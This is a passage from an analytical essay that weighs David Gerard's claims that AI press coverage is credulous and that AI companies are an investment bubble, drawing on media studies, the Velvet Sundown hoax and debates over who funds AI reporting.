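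OpenAI gave up sales by holding back a working product, which is some evidence that its safety talk wasn't only for show. It isn't strong evidence, because the announcement also advertised how convincing the voices were, and an ordinary company might hold back a tool useful to fraudsters for fear of lawsuits. The decision also concerned impersonation, a very different danger from human extinction, and a decision made in 2024 doesn't show what Altman believed when he talked to senators in 2023.

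### What the companies are worth

None of these results refutes Gerard's financial claim. A company that sells a very capable model still has to pay for data centres. If competition keeps prices low, customers may get most of the benefit while investors lose money.

People who disagree about AI's usefulness can agree that the financial risk is large. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, Bateman and Zitron (2025) debated an investment boom. According to the podcast's introduction, the boom was the biggest mania in decades, and investors could crash the American stock market and start a recession if they have bet wrongly. Gerard is much more certain and says the bubble must burst, but the 1/200 summary gives the timing only as "at some point". A forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong, so reporters should treat it as cautiously as a company's promise of future profits.

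People have been right about a technology and wrong about its price before. Bloomberg's *'I Believe It's a Bubble'* (2025) recalled the technology writer George Gilder, who said in late 2000 that "a new economy is emerging" from fibre-optic cable. Global Crossing, which had laid such cable under the oceans, went bankrupt in 2002, but its network kept carrying internet traffic.

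## Is AI coverage as credulous as he says?

Critics picked out the stories about the drone, the hackers and the country song because something was wrong with them. Such examples show that reporters make a certain mistake, but not how often they make it, which depends on the total number of stories. The European Commission's research service, JRC (2025), counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. A hundred terrible articles would be about one in 3,000 of these.

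A fair test would choose stories by a rule that ignores their quality, such as every article in certain newspapers whose main subject is AI. Two or more people would read each story separately and record whether the reporter had asked anyone without a stake in its claims. Someone would also have to check whether those claims were true. Researchers have often counted sources and judged tone, but checking thousands of claims is far more work, so the published numbers are mostly indirect evidence of credulity.

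### What researchers have counted

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reviewed the research in 2024 and came to a conclusion close to Gerard's. He wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes claims about the technology at face value. His main example was his institute's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate*, which analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

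Nielsen also cited Canadian researchers who had found very few critical voices in the established press, and a review of thirty studies in which most researchers found largely positive coverage. But he acknowledged that most of this work predated the boom in generative AI. Researchers found early on that British headlines about the new tools alternated between great promise and imminent danger.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, sampled New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted in them, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. She took this as a sign that the industry's priorities influence the newspaper. They may, but a reporter can hardly write about OpenAI without quoting it, and quoting people doesn't mean believing them. Barakat also didn't state how many articles she sampled.

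*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) has the most useful numbers. It covers all 208 articles with AI as a central topic that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published from July 2021 to June 2022. Three trained graduate students recorded whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it quoted were invested in the product under discussion.

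| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A quarter of the articles quoted only people with a stake in the product. In some of these, the reporters supplied the criticism themselves. That leaves 37 articles, about 18% of the sample, that were mainly favourable and quoted no outsider. Some of them were probably accurate, and a reporter can check a claim without quoting anyone, so 18% is a rough upper limit on the share of stories that praised a product purely on its makers' word. The choice of sources also may not have caused the favourable tone, since an editor who wants a favourable product feature has little reason to ask for a critic.

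Vicsek and her colleagues found little hype. Grand promises were rare, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. The Wall Street Journal, which Gerard had praised in 2020 as a paper with good incentives, was the most favourable to AI of the three, with 58% of its articles mainly about benefits. It also ran articles attacking AI hype, so favourable coverage need not be gullible. But all these articles appeared before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether Castor and Gerard were right about the press in 2023.

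In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit disputed the claim that journalists had systematically hyped AI, after examining an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023. Magalhães still thought that journalists had "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by presenting AI as inevitable.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models judge 8,924 articles about AI that twelve English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that a North American article had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But the chance was 41% for North American articles that weren't mainly about AI. By this measure, American and Canadian reporters' negativity about AI reflected their negativity in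 general, and they were slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

Negative coverage is weak evidence against Gerard's criticism, because he also objects to reporters who repeat warnings of doom. An article that repeated such a warning without checking it would probably count as both negative in Piper and Pearman's data and credulous by Gerard's standard.

There are fewer figures for 2025. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 498 articles from that year about AI in Danish companies. Judging tone by the headline and subheading, they rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Trade publications were more positive than national news media, as Gerard would expect, and companies that did not use AI got little attention. But Danish business news is a poor guide to how American reporters treat OpenAI, and the American counts of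 who gets quoted are older.

Gerard's complaint that the industry has too much say in AI news therefore has decent support, but there is much less support for the idea that most AI stories are hype.

### The false spokesman

Credulous reporting about AI isn't always favorable to it. In June 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify and was soon getting nearly a million monthly listens. Many people suspected that AI had made the music. A man calling himself Andrew Frelon, who had nothing to do with the band, noticed that the band had almost no social media presence and that reporters couldn't reach it. He renamed an old Twitter account after the band and added its publicity pictures. Then he had ChatGPT write a series of angry posts accusing journalists of never asking for comment, and tagged the journalists.

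Webworm's *Rolling Stone Gets Hoaxed About a Hoax* includes Frelon's own account of what followed. Several outlets added his posts to their articles without speaking to him, and others asked for interviews. He found out their deadlines and sent his answers about an hour beforehand, which left little time for checking. Meanwhile, the real band had linked its Twitter account from its Spotify page and announced that it had no others. Few reporters asked Frelon about the discrepancy, and he told those who did that the band was a collective whose members had different approaches.

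On 2 July he gave two telephone interviews. The Washington Post's reporter pressed him on his connection to the band and seemed unconvinced. Rolling Stone's reporter, as far as Frelon could recall, never mentioned the second account and pressed him about AI instead. Frelon gradually admitted that the band had used Suno, an AI music generator. He admitted this to protect the bigger lie that he spoke for the band. Rolling Stone ran the story as "AI Band The Velvet Sundown Used Suno, Is an Art Hoax, Spokesperson Admits". It later changed the headline and added a disclaimer, but Stereogum, a music site, was still repeating the claim when Webworm wrote about it.

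Most of these details rest on the word of Frelon, a self-confessed liar, though Rolling Stone's disclaimer supports the central one. The band probably did use AI, but Rolling Stone was wrong about who its source was, and a look at the band's Spotify page would have raised doubts about that.

The reporter was hardly an AI promoter. He suspected the band and got the confession he expected. As with Colonel Hamilton's drone story, reporters believed an admission too readily, and neither AI industry funding nor enthusiasm for AI explains that.

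### Other critics of the press

Some of Gerard's argument is common among press critics. *AI Evangelists Won’t Stop Highlighting The Danger Of Their Technology* (2024), from the Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, made the same comparison with crypto. It pointed out that FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried had gained influence over the rules for his industry by asking Congress to regulate it, and accused Altman of copying him. It also called journalists "willful rubes", which is harsher than Gerard had been about crypto reporters.

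The public radio programme On the Media gave more examples that listeners could check in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine* (2024). Loewinger recalled a 60 Minutes report that a Google program had taught itself Bengali. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed out that, according to Google's own documents, the program had been trained on Bengali. News programmes also repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The journalist Julia Angwin told Loewinger that an MIT researcher had put the score at the 48th percentile. Much of the dispute was over the comparison group. OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it before.

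Angwin's other example was Devin, which a startup called Cognition advertised as an AI software engineer. The public couldn't try it, but Wired and Bloomberg wrote enthusiastic articles. Carl Brown, a programmer with 35 years' experience, then repeated a task from one of Cognition's videos in 36 minutes. The timestamps in the video showed that Devin had taken more than six hours, and Brown said it had spent time fixing its own errors. AI programming tools have improved a lot since then, but readers in 2024 got the wrong idea of what Devin could do.

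Angwin thought that journalists should "assess the present and the recent past" and not try to predict the future. Gerard doesn't follow that rule, since he predicts a crash. The rule also works badly when a technology is improving quickly, because a reporter who describes only what it can do today gives readers little warning of what is coming.

Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter whom Loewinger also interviewed, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on who pays. When he filed quick stories about companies such as Uber, he found himself using their words and calling a paid taxi trip a "rideshare". Kaiser, in *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, similarly objected to the word "AI", which reporters used both for existing chatbots and for imagined machines as capable as a person. Gerard had made much the same complaint about blockchain vendors.

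On the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, host Paris Marx criticised a famous 2023 article by Kevin Roose. Roose described a two-hour conversation in which a chatbot said it wanted to be alive and asked him to leave his wife. Marx thought the article wrongly attributed thoughts and feelings to the chatbot. Such writing may not be typical. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, and concludes that descriptions of AI as having a mind were present but not dominant.

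### Newton and Marx

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, thought the sceptics were the ones misleading people. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in December 2024, he divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and counted himself in the second group.

Newton's main target was Gary Marcus, who had for years published questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. By 2023, Newton wrote, GPT-4 could answer the questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed. Marcus replied that models often learn the exact examples he has published and still miss slight variations. Newton accused the sceptics of staring at "the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers raised the ceiling. He worried that people who expected AI to vanish would not prepare for the harm it could do.

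Marx replied a week later in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, arguing that Newton had set up a false choice because AI can work badly and still be dangerous. Marx also wrote that many of the success stories on Newton's list did not support his claims about them, and reminded readers that Newton had come to "deeply regret" keeping an open mind about crypto. Others also thought Newton's division of the sceptics was too crude. Willison (2024), a programmer, linked to an essay by Benjamin Riley that sorted them into at least nine groups.

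Gerard doesn't fit Newton's description perfectly either, since he and Castor had allowed that the technology "does things".

Newton's view of where the technology was heading has held up better than that of Marx, who called human-level AI "little more than a sci-fi dream". But Newton's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He got the figure of 300 million weekly ChatGPT users from OpenAI, a reported fall in scam losses from a bank that was using AI, and a reported huge rise in attempted cyberattacks from Amazon's head of security. He also treated the industry's planned spending as a sign that it had seen something real, after admitting that investors had been wrong about crypto. A reporter can trust interested parties too much and still be right, so later events don't reliably show whether the reporting was careful.

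### Who pays the reporters and the sceptics

One remedy for poor coverage is to train more specialists. An employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for AI reporting, argued for this in *The Case for Journalism on AI* in early 2025. A colleague had estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time. The center's fellowship offered training, $50,000 and nine months in a newsroom.

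The employee also complained that many outlets treated talk of human-level AI as "mere marketing hype". A commenter objected that scepticism was a valid opinion, and said that blogs like Pivot to AI did a good job of collecting AI's failures. The employee conceded that the charge of hype was "not baseless".

There is some evidence that the training works. On the Tarbell Center's fundraising page, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote that the center's fellows had read his papers before interviewing him and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. He was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, so he was not a neutral judge.

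The center's funders have strong views about AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of grants, puts the center's income at about $26 million, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving was formerly Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Castor and Gerard had traced the Statement on AI Risk to. On its fundraising page, the center listed journalists' scepticism about the risks of advanced AI among the problems it wanted to solve.

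OpenAI complained about this money in 2025, after NBC News reported that the company was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Tarbell paid the reporter, and one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting, and Tarbell said it never directs coverage. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by a group with a point of view.

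The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most common subjects. It didn't compare them with articles by other AI reporters, who may write about the same subjects. A better test would compare the fellows' articles with those by colleagues on the same desk. That could still miss some of the donors' influence, because donors can decide which subjects get an extra reporter even if they have no say in the articles.

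In October 2026 Tarbell promised $10 million for AI journalism by the end of 2027, and the first grant, of $480,000, went to a new NPR podcast by Roose and Newton (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The grant came years after Roose's crypto guide and almost two years after Newton's attack on the sceptics, so it can't explain either. AI companies pay newsrooms too. In September 2026 OpenAI added $10 million, half of it in credits for its products, to a fellowship programme that helps newsrooms use AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

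Gerard has an incentive of his own, because he asks his readers for money. Being paid by readers does protect a writer from sponsors, as he argued in 2020. But people who pay for attacks on AI presumably want to read that AI is failing, and they can stop paying if he says a new model is good.

He was mocking bitcoin years before he had a book to sell, so sceptical readers probably found a writer who already agreed with them rather than buying his opinions. The pressure would then show mainly in what he leaves out, and in whether he corrects mistakes that made AI look worse than it is as readily as those that made it look better.
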